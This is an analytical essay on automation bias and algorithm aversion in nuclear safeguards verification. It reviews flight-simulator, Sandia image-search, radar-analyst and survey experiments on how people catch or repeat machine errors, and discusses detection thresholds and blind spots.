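# Automation Bias and Human Judgment in Machine-Assisted Verification of Agreements

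## What automation bias is and where people enter the verification process

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, and so to repeat the machine's errors. Psychologists working with NASA described it in the 1990s in studies of aircraft cockpits, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, driving and military command. It also matters for verification, the work of checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. The main example here is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards staff use software to help sort satellite images, surveillance video and documents, and then decide what the results mean.

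People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is giving a machine's output less weight than its reliability warrants. Both tendencies matter when deciding how much decision authority inspectors should keep, meaning the right to make the final choice of which site to inspect. Giving inspectors that authority adds little if they approve whatever the software ranks first, and they gain little from the software if they ignore its ranking.

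### One image, from orbit to inspection request

Software came into this work because of the volume of imagery. Andersson (2000), in *IAEA Safeguards*, planned an imagery unit for the agency in which four experts would handle three cases a week and several hundred images a year. Two decades later, Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues (2021), all IAEA staff, described in *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* a commercial fleet of more than 180 satellites that passes over a given location seven times a day on average. A picture on every pass would give about 2,500 images of one site a year.

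Suppose a state has declared a plant that makes reactor fuel, and a satellite photographs a building behind the plant that was not there a month earlier. Someone first had to request that photograph. Analysts can choose the target themselves or follow a cue from a coarser sensor. Lafitte and colleagues explain that the IAEA uses radar for such cues because it works at night and through cloud, and can survey large areas for places that deserve a sharper look. Ten-metre imagery is enough to detect the construction of a large nuclear complex, but telling casks from cylinders takes a resolution of half a metre or better. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (2025) describes software that takes over much of this step. It assigns satellites to cues, sends the requests to the operators and runs detectors on the pictures that come back. A person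 using such a system may accept a list of targets without ever seeing the places that were dropped from it, so a site can escape attention before any analyst has looked at anything.

The next step is the flag, a machine's signal that an image, record or site deserves human attention. In *Exploitation of high frequency acquisition of imagery from satellite constellations*, Warner, Keskinen and Rutkowski proposed a system for the IAEA that would align each new image with hundreds or thousands of earlier ones of the same site, mark what had changed, and rate the change by its type and by the stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. It would then alert the analyst responsible for the site. Such software makes mistakes. The model in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets* (2025) found most of the structures of interest in images of nuclear activity, but it missed the others (false negatives)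 and sometimes flagged places where there was nothing to find (false positives).

When the analyst opens the alert, she can accept it and write up the new building, or reject it as a warehouse of no interest. She can also miss something, such as a trench at the other end of the image, while studying the marked rectangle. Images without a flag may stay unopened unless she makes an independent search, which means examining the raw data without relying on the machine's flags.

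In the design of Warner and colleagues, the system also learns from the analyst's verdict, so a wrong rejection could affect later flags. Training can also affect how much people trust the system. Developers who train a classifier with human help commonly ask people about the images on which the classifier is least certain, since those answers improve it fastest. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, varied which images people saw during such training. Those who saw only images the classifier was confident about changed fewer of its labels and trusted it more. An analyst may trust the software too little after seeing mostly doubtful cases, or too much after seeing mostly easy ones.

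A senior colleague might then review the write-up and could approve it, send it back or ask for another image. However, the reviewer does not see the flags that the analyst rejected unless the office deliberately samples them. If the write-up includes the machine's rating, the reviewer may also rely on the same output that swayed the analyst.

Several steps separate an approved finding from an inspection. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the agency validates information from outside sources, compares it with its other information, raises questions with the state and follows up as necessary. Officials may accept the state's explanation of the building, reject it, or fail to notice that it leaves something out. If doubts remain, they can request access. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to safeguards agreements that states began to adopt in 1997,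 widened the agency's right to visit locations of concern.

People formally have authority over decisions in most of the verification process. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 outside experts, concludes that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, and that people still need to validate its outputs. Such a rule establishes who signs off, but that person may not have reached an independent judgment.

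### Machine errors and human errors

A false positive does no harm to the inspected state if somebody catches it. A person who acts on it makes a commission error, which means acting on a machine's output when it is wrong. An omission error means missing something because the machine did not flag it. The table shows how the software's output and the analyst's response combine.

| Software | At the site | Analyst goes along with the software | Analyst departs from it |
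|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Violation | The case goes forward | A missed violation; a sign of algorithm aversion if she underrates the software |
| Flag | Nothing | Commission error | Correct override |
| No flag | Violation | Omission error | A find through independent search |
| No flag | Nothing | No action, correctly | Wasted effort, or a mistaken referral |

An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Overrides can be right or wrong, so counting them does not by itself measure good judgment. The same problem arises when inspectors depart from a computer's ranking.

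Authors use the term "automation bias" differently. Iuzzolino and colleagues use it for trusting too little as well as too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) follows an older usage in human-factors research, where over-reliance is "misuse" and neglect is "disuse". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term only for over-reliance and discuss a bias against automation separately.

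Kahn and colleagues give an example that is close to verification. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office showed money missing from local branches, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Kahn and colleagues stress how unlikely it was that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft, and how much evidence pointed to the software. A state accused because of a false alarm would be in a similar position, although it would have diplomats to argue its case.

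### The flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran the founding experiments with their colleagues. In *Automation Bias*, they attributed the errors to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. To test this idea, they needed tasks in which the right answer was always on display.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the cleanest of these tests. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. If they did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had only the map and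 gauges, while the other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told the group with the aid that it could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid failed on twelve of the 100 events. On six it displayed nothing, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (Elsewhere the report puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but its own averages give 59%.) On the other six the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, or about 65%. Only one student never followed the wrong advice, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

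Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. According to the averages in Skitka, the aid's users gave about eleven more correct responses than the other students on the 88 events that it handled correctly. On the twelve where it failed, they got fewer than six right, while the students without it got nearly all twelve. Whether such an aid is worth having thus depends on how serious its failures are. Every event counted the same in the simulator, but in verification the few events that software misses could include the violation that the system exists to find.

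People can stop checking a machine even when they underestimate its reliability. The students estimated that the aid reported about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots behaved in much the same way. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. People's accounts of how they use a machine are therefore weak evidence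 of how they actually use it, and an inspectorate that asks its analysts whether they verify every flag may learn little from the answers.

In a follow-up experiment to test remedies, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's directives, others that they must, and a third group received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive. Neither the second crew member nor the on-screen prompt affected either kind of error. The explanation reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary instructions, but did not change omission errors. The result for pairs should concern anyone who relies on senior review as a safeguard, though the parallel is loose. The second student watched the same screen as the first while solving arithmetic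 problems on the side, which is a different job from searching the raw image before seeing any flag, as a reviewer might.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to image analysts. Most of the numbers come from students who had seconds to respond, while an analyst has training and more time. But the students could see that the aid was wrong by checking a gauge that was always right, and an analyst has no such gauge. She may look hard at a grey roof and still not know what is under it, and this ambiguity might make people rely more on the software.

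### The evidence as of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, which is close to the definition from the 1990s. More than 100 experts helped to prepare the report, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It reports evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and concludes that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

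In one experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In verification, effort can likewise sway an analyst's decision, largely regardless of what the image shows. If an analyst can dismiss a flag with one click but has to write a memo to pass it on, the interface favours dismissal. It favours commission errors if dismissal is what requires the memo.

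Bengio and colleagues mention remedies such as giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs, making them slow down and deliberate, and holding them accountable for the result. Organisations can also run "reliance drills", periodic tests of whether staff lean too heavily on AI. These measures all take time, and people often hand work to AI because it is convenient. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians, three months after getting AI support, were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. That is one study in one profession, but if analysts lose skill in the same way, independent search becomes a less reliable check just as the office comes to depend on it.

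### Thresholds and the habit of dismissing flags

The number of flags an analyst sees depends on the detection threshold, which someone set earlier. Detection software commonly scores each location and flags those that score above the threshold. Suppose the new building behind the fuel plant scores 62 out of 100. With a threshold of 70, it isn't flagged, which is a false negative if the building is part of a violation. With a threshold of 50, it is flagged, but so are any patches of melting snow and rows of parked lorries that score between 50 and 70, which are false positives. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite. Software that better distinguishes violations from harmless changes can reduce both.

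The exchange affects people's behaviour as well as their workload. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm system raises a flag, from reliance, which in this narrow sense means relaxing when it doesn't. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people watched for drone collisions with an imperfect warning aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Compliance was higher with the aid that tended to miss, and reliance was higher with the aid that tended to raise false alarms. Users have reason to respond to an aid that seldom raises false alarms, and to relax when an aid that sounds readily is silent. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a questionnaire about trust alone would not have predicted the difference in behaviour.

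A low threshold may therefore lead an inspectorate's analysts to stop taking flags seriously, and also to stop looking where there are none. It is less certain whether false alarms or misses do more damage overall. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that false alarms have often hurt performance and trust more than misses did, but mostly in tasks where detection was difficult. An earlier experiment found that the two affected trust about equally when both were easy to see. Satellite analysis probably belongs with the difficult tasks, since an analyst may never learn which unflagged sites were violations.

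False positives can accumulate quickly. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sites, 10 have a hidden violation. The software detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the sites without one.

- Real violations flagged: 90% of 10, which is 9.
- Compliant sites flagged: 5% of 9,990, which is about 500.
- All flags: about 509, of which 9 are real, or fewer than one in 50.

An analyst who checks ten flags a day would find a real violation about every sixth working day, if she recognised it. The other flags would be false alarms, so she would learn to treat flags as meaningless. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes the same problem in computer security, where tired operators ignore a display that "cries wolf". Doubting any single flag is reasonable at these rates, but the doubt becomes algorithm aversion when the analyst stops examining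 flags. This habit is hard to correct on the job because rejecting a flag is rarely a mistake. Someone who rejected all 509 flags without opening them would be right about 98% of the time, but would miss all nine violations that the software had found.

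## Experiments on image search for nuclear safeguards

An inspectorate can seldom measure how many of the software's errors its analysts catch, but experimenters can because they decide what each image contains. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, ran a series of such experiments with safeguards in mind. They studied how people search an image with the help of software that is sometimes wrong.

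### The search for a letter T

Most of the evidence comes from a task that requires no knowledge of nuclear plants. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people looked at grey, cloudy images with ten letters scattered over them. All the letters resembled a T, but most had an off-centre crossbar and counted as Ls. Participants had to decide whether the image contained a true T, with its crossbar exactly in the middle. The T could point in any direction, and some letters were almost the same grey as the cloud behind them.

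The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each earned two dollars for 120 images and wasn't told whether their answers were right. Matzen and colleagues excluded 200 of the 1,635 participants for failing attention checks or getting fewer than 60% of the images right.

In the first experiment, 37 people searching without help found about 74% of the targets and classified 80% of all images correctly. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, an IAEA symposium paper by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, gives the unaided accuracy as 79%, with 90% correct on images without a target and 72% on images with one.

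The other four experiments added a blue box, which the instructions described as the output of a machine-learning algorithm. The experimenters actually drew the boxes themselves, so they controlled how often the supposed model was wrong and in what way. A false positive was a box around an L in an image with no T. A false negative was an image with a T but no box. A third type of error combined the two, with a box around an L and an unmarked T elsewhere in the image. The instructions warned that the boxes might not always be accurate and that the participant had to answer correctly regardless.

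### Better software, fewer errors caught

For the second experiment, Matzen and colleagues recruited people with a record of good work on the platform, and 208 remained in the analysis. Each person worked with a model whose accuracy was 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%. People with the 50% model classified 87% of the images correctly, well above the unaided score, and those with the 95% model reached 97%. A poor model could help because people almost always agreed with its correct outputs, which saved them a search, and rejected many of its wrong ones.

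Gastelum and colleagues conclude from this that developers should aim for reasonable performance and stop chasing small improvements. However, the comparison behind that advice is confounded, because the unaided searchers came from the platform's general pool. When people from that pool later searched the same images with a model that was right 70% of the time, they scored 80% to 86%, while the experienced workers had scored 91%. Some of the apparent benefit of a model that was right half the time may therefore come from better participants.

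The table shows how people dealt with the model's errors. The third experiment had 587 participants from the general pool, some of whom saw errors of only one type.

| | Model right 70% | Model right 80% | Model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced workers, mixed errors** | | | |
| All images classified correctly | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| False positives rejected | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| False negatives found | 66% | 67% | 52% |
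| **General pool, one type of error** | | | |
| False positives rejected | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| False negatives found | 48% | 43% | 37% |

People did better overall as the model improved, but they tended to catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. They were worst at catching false negatives. Even the experienced workers found no more than about two-thirds of the targets the model missed, whereas people with no model found 74% of targets.

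It is less certain that people find fewer false negatives as a model gets better. Gastelum and colleagues state this as a finding, but in the later article Matzen and colleagues see little or no decline, because people found false negatives so hard to spot at every level of model accuracy. In the third experiment, the share found fell from 48% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Among people for whom two-thirds of the errors were false negatives, it fell significantly, from 46% with the 70% model to 26% with the 90% model. In the fifth experiment, though, people rejected more false positives when the model was better. The percentages for the better models also rest on few images. A 90% model makes only 12 errors in 120 images, and in the mixed sets only four of those were plain false negatives.

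Matzen and colleagues also asked people afterwards how accurate they thought the model had been. Among those whose model was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy had answered correctly on 67% of the images where it erred, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. Overestimating a model could make people search less, but people could also overestimate a model because they missed its errors.

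### Why an unmarked image is harder to check

To check a box, a participant only has to look at the letter inside it. When an image has no box, she has to examine all ten letters, and she may still miss a faint T. She also can't easily tell when to stop, because an image with no T looks the same to her as one whose T she has missed.

The response times in the third experiment suggest that people make the two kinds of error for different reasons. Those who wrongly accepted a false positive answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not looked properly at the letter in the box. When the software gave a false negative, people who missed the target spent about as long on the image as people who found it, which suggests that many of them searched and failed. Omission errors of that kind are due more to the difficulty of the image than to trust in the software, so a reminder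 to stay alert may get people to look inside a box but won't help them see a faint T.

Trust probably still plays some part, because even the experienced workers found fewer of the unmarked targets than unaided people did. The size of the gap in the general pool is misleading, because the 60% cut-off removed careless people from the unaided group but kept many of them in the aided groups. Someone who agreed with every box and never searched would have scored at least 70% with these models and stayed in the analysis, while someone who clicked at random without a model would usually have scored below 60% and been excluded.

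The last two experiments tested whether instructions could help people find targets that the model had missed. In the fourth, some participants read that correctly identifying the images without a T was the most important part of the task. With the 70% model, they found 51% of the missed targets, compared with 28% for people whose instructions stressed all images equally. With the 90% model, the figures were 38% and 30%. In the fifth experiment, one group read that the model might miss a T, that this was its most concerning error, and that they should look out for it. They found only about 31% of the missed targets, no better than the others. People who read a general warning about model errors did slightly better, finding 35% to 41%.

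The first instruction may have worked because it asked people to confirm that each unmarked image was empty. Skitka's explanation of omission errors gave her students no such task, and it did not reduce the errors. An inspectorate could similarly ask analysts to certify that each unflagged image is clear, instead of asking them, as it does now, to watch for things the software missed. Even with the best instruction, however, people failed to find at least half of the missed targets.

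### Cooling towers, experts and novices

The second Sandia task was closer to safeguards work. People looked at photographs from public sources and decided whether they showed a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide, waisted kind found at many power plants. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam whose source was out of view. The simulated model was right 80% of the time. Most participants again came from Mechanical Turk, but Gastelum and colleagues also recruited a few nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia.

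The novices gained most from correct boxes and lost most from wrong outputs. They were more likely to misclassify an image when the model was wrong about it than when they had no model. The experts also gained from correct outputs, but they did no worse with wrong outputs than with no help.

*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) found that false positives in the letter task reduced accuracy only when the model was at its most accurate. With cooling towers, they did harm when the model was 80% accurate. *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021) found that people's overall performance on photographs without a tower fell when the model's output was added. Anyone can see whether a crossbar is centred, but a novice who isn't sure what a cooling tower looks like can't easily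 check the model's box and may defer to it.

This problem is worse when the task is difficult. In the project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues note that novices relied on the model more than experts did on the hardest cooling-tower images. The Catalan research institution ICREA (2025) describes a similar pattern in a face-matching experiment. When the experimenters reversed the AI's advice to simulate a malfunction, the reversed advice harmed people's performance more than good advice helped it, particularly in difficult cases.

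The reassuring result for experts may not always hold for safeguards analysts, even though they are experts. Gastelum and colleagues expect that analysts will sometimes have to judge unfamiliar technology, and may then decide more like novices. The experiment also included so few experts that it could have missed a real harm. Cooling towers are among the easiest nuclear-related structures to recognise, but an analyst who knows a great deal about reactors may still be unable to tell what a trench or a plain roof is part of. Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022) compared the two Sandia tasks in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, and advise testing software in the setting where people will use it, especially when the target is ill-defined.

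### Tests with working analysts

*The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 12 expert radar image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Radar images do not look like photographs and are difficult to interpret. Each image contained between 10 and 18 objects, some of them military targets and the rest distractors, and the analysts marked every object they thought was a target. In half the blocks, red rectangles showed the suggestions of a simulated recognition system. The experimenters told the analysts whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the rectangles marked real targets. For comparison, the analysts also searched mirror images of the same scenes without rectangles.

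| Share of rectangles on real targets | Targets found, with aid / without | Distractors wrongly marked, with aid / without |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% / 58% | 27% / 18% |
| 50% | 69% / 69% | 23% / 24% |
| 33% | 52% / 66% | 21% / 26% |

With the reliable aid, the analysts found more targets and marked more distractors. With the unreliable one, they marked fewer of both and found fewer targets than they did alone. Setter and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell targets from distractors and how much evidence they require before calling something a target. The aid's reliability changed how much evidence the analysts required, but the researchers found no sign that it changed their ability.

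With 12 analysts and 12 images in each block, a modest change in ability could have gone undetected, and the unaided scores themselves varied from 58% to 69%. Still, these were experts doing something close to their own job, and the poor aid reduced the share of targets they found by about 14 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with the Sandia finding that even a half-right model helps. But the Israeli analysts knew how unreliable their aid was, whereas the Sandia participants had only a general warning. Telling analysts that a tool is bad may lead them to discount good evidence along with the tool's suggestions. Setter and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving analysts valid figures on reliability. They did not test giving a separate confidence level for each marked object, but they argue that this would be better still, because analysts could then relax their standards only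 where the system was likely to be right.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) studied Sandia staff whose job is to decide whether documents contain classified information. Documents are also evidence in safeguards, and a missed classified passage is a false negative, like a missed target in image search. In the first experiment, 14 reviewers read 24 excerpts of about ten lines each. Correct suggestions improved their judgments and wrong ones made them worse. The clearest harm was a 25% fall in detection, compared with excerpts that carried no suggestion, when a model labelled a classified excerpt as unclassified and supported the label with a score, a list of terms and highlighted words. A wrong label with no supporting material caused no significant drop. The reviewers may have taken the extra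 material as evidence, although the two labels came from different kinds of model, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

In the second experiment, seven reviewers read whole documents of up to 113 pages. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut their review time by 42%. Wrong suggestions made no clear difference, but with seven people the estimate was very imprecise. Reviewers who accepted a wrong "unclassified" label were more confident than those who correctly rejected the model's suggestion. A senior colleague who used confidence to decide which findings to check would therefore have missed some of the errors.

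In other tasks, more information from the software seems to help. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood 2023) asked people to count features in images and texts, such as the four-door cars in a picture, and showed them a count from a supposed AI system. One version gave a single number. Another gave the output of six algorithms, with statistics for choosing among them. Hood reports that experienced professionals were more accurate with the fuller version, though they engaged with it only grudgingly. They were also more accurate, and disliked the system less, when they could choose the version, whichever they chose. They said they relied more on the fuller advice, but their answers showed that they did not, a mismatch like that of the pilots in the engine-fire simulation.

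### The advice to tolerate false positives

Gastelum and colleagues recommend that developers lower the detection threshold for safeguards software, accepting more false positives in return for fewer false negatives. Their reasons are that people correct false positives more easily and that missing a relevant object does more damage. They also expect senior analysts to catch false positives that get past the first reader. In *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report that the IAEA's safeguards department has zero tolerance for false negatives in some uses of machine learning.

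The third letter experiment comes closest to testing this advice, because it kept the number of errors constant and changed the proportion of false positives to false negatives. With the 90% model, people who saw mostly false positives rejected 89% of them and found 44% of the false negatives. People who saw mostly false negatives rejected 50% of the false positives and found 26% of the false negatives. The difference for false negatives fell just short of statistical significance, but it fits the idea that easily seen errors keep people alert to the others.

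In that experiment, however, one false positive replaced one false negative. In real use, a lower threshold may add hundreds of false positives for each extra violation it finds. In the earlier hypothetical of 10,000 sites with 10 violations, the software found nine of the violations and produced about 500 false positives. If a lower threshold caught the tenth but raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%, analysts would have about 500 more flags to examine. Targets were far more common in the letter task. In the second experiment, 60% of the images contained one, and even the half-right model put 32 of its 72 boxes on a real T.

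When correct flags were scarcer, with only a third of the rectangles marking real targets, the expert Israeli analysts found fewer targets than they did without the system. Software tuned to avoid false negatives could therefore lead analysts to miss more targets. With the lower threshold in the hypothetical case, only about one flag in 100 would be real, a far smaller share than either group of experimenters tested. Skitka's results with pairs suggest that senior review may not help much either.

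The advice is strongest for an image that an analyst already has open, where a few extra boxes on objects she knows well take only seconds of her time. It is much weaker for software that chooses among thousands of sites, because each false positive gives the analyst another site to examine.

### A violator who knows the blind spot

Suppose the model misses a share *m* of targets, and people recover a share *r* of the missed targets through their own search. If people also accept every correct flag, the model and the people together miss a share *m*(1 − *r*) of all targets. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

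| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the model misses, *m* | 20% | 5% |
| Share of those that people recover, *r* | 60% | 20% |
| Targets missed by both, *m*(1 − *r*) | 8% | 4% |
| Escape chance for a violator who knows the blind spot, 1 − *r* | 40% | 80% |

People are much less vigilant with the stronger model, yet only half as many targets escape, because the model's improvement outweighs the drop in vigilance. With the weaker model, people fail to recover 40% of the targets the model misses. That share can rise at most 2.5-fold, to 100%, so in this example a new model that cut its own misses by more than a factor of 2.5 would reduce the number of escaped targets even if people stopped searching altogether.

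The calculation assumes that violations are distributed at random among the things the model can and cannot detect. But a state hiding a plant could learn that the software fails on buildings under a certain kind of roof, and build such a roof. The model would then miss the plant every time and only people could find it, so the chance that the plant escapes detection would be 1 − *r*. That chance is 40% with the weaker model and 80% with the stronger one.

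Which model is better depends on how many violators know the blind spot. Let *q* be their share. The average chance of escape is (1 − *r*) × [*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*], which comes to 0.08 + 0.32*q* for the weaker model and 0.04 + 0.76*q* for the stronger one. The two are equal when *q* is 1/11, so the weaker model with more vigilant people catches more violators if more than about one in eleven knows the blind spot.

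Vigilance declined less in the experiment than in this example. For participants in the third letter experiment who saw only false negatives, the 70% model missed 45% of all targets, and participants found 48% of those. The 90% model missed 15%, and participants found 37% of those. Participants and model together missed about 23% of targets with the 70% model and 9% with the 90% model, while the chance of escaping detection in the blind spot rose only from 52% to 63%. On these figures, the weaker model would be the better choice only if more than half of all violators knew the blind spot.

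Those recovery rates are not a reliable guide to how an inspectorate would perform, though. Analysts have more at stake than online participants paid two dollars, and may search harder. But the things they look for are almost never there, and people miss rare targets more often. The experimenters also placed the simulated errors in the letter task deliberately, so the errors were unrelated to how hard an image was. Real software may fail on the same faint or unusual images that people do, and a violator who disguises a building will try to fool both.

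## Experiments on who trusts and who discounts machine advice

In the image-search experiments, the software's marks were on the picture from the start, so the researchers could not tell how each person would have answered alone. In other experiments, people answer first, then see the advice and can change their answer. Researchers can then measure how much weight people give the advice and whether it makes them more accurate.

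### A survey experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used this method with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look.

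After the participant gave her first answer, a supposed team member usually offered its own identification, and she could keep or change her answer. The experiment randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its identification was right. In about one in nine rounds, the participant received no advice and her first answer stood.

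Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of the participants' skill. If participants switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in a little under half of those cases.

Most of the effects Horowitz and Kahn measured were small. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch their answers, and harder rounds made them 3.5 points more likely to. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI had no consistent effect. People switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was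 still in testing, they switched more often for the AI.

The best-known result relates people's background in AI to how often they switch their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured this background with an index that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that people at the bottom of the index switch 20% of the time. The rate peaks at 25% for people with some background and falls to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They interpret the results to mean that the least informed are somewhat averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge rely on them too much, and the best informed rely on them about as much as they should.

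The data support the rise better than the fall. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for an index score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people who know nothing about AI. Few participants scored near the top, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The curve is also a problematic measure of bias because it records only whether a person switched, so correcting a mistake counts the same as making one. If the best and least informed people switch at similar rates, we need evidence about which advice they followed to show that one group is well calibrated and the other averse. Horowitz and Kahn provide some of this evidence in an appendix. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches prompted by AI advice were improvements for those with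 little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

### When following advice is a mistake

Bias depends on whether a person follows a machine's good advice more often than its bad advice. Following a machine's advice isn't in itself a bias, even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

Suppose an analyst sorts 400 images into two categories and gets 75% of them right on her own. Her software gets 90% right, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. They will disagree on 120 images, with the software right on 90 of them and the analyst right on 30. The table shows how well she does under four ways of settling the disagreements.

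| When the software disagrees, the analyst | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Images right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| never switches | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| switches half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| always switches | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| judges each case | 90% | 30% | 93% |

The analyst who always switches makes 30 commission errors, but she still does much better than she would alone. If she cannot tell which advice is bad, she is right to rely on the software this much. Only the analyst who judges each case does better than the software, because she follows good advice far more often than bad.

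The gap between the two rates also matters to how much authority an inspector should keep. If she overrides good and bad rankings equally often, her overrides give no information about which rankings are bad. They only move accuracy from the software's level towards her own, which helps if she is the better judge and does harm if she is not.

To measure either rate, an experimenter must know the right answers and separate the cases where the advice contradicted a participant's first answer from those where it agreed, because keeping an answer that the advice supports is not a sign of distrust.

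On this view, the advice in the aircraft experiment was unusual because it was right only half the time in a two-way choice, so it contained no information. Anyone who can identify aircraft better than chance loses accuracy, on average, by following such advice. Participants could not know this because they got no feedback after the practice rounds. Most also had little accuracy to lose, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of five, barely better than guessing.

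### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 702 | 236 |
| Year of the survey | 2022 | 2025 |
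| Men | 43% | 72% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Wrong AI advice followed, easier rounds | 18% | 8% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. After adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

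Skill and effort could also explain much of the difference. The practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft, yet young members of the public scored 52%, so many of them either could not do the task or did not try. People who are guessing have no reason to defend their answers, unlike a cadet who can see the shape of the tail. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this, because five rounds measure skill only crudely. The cadets also came from a single American school and received a little course credit for taking part. They answered three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar.

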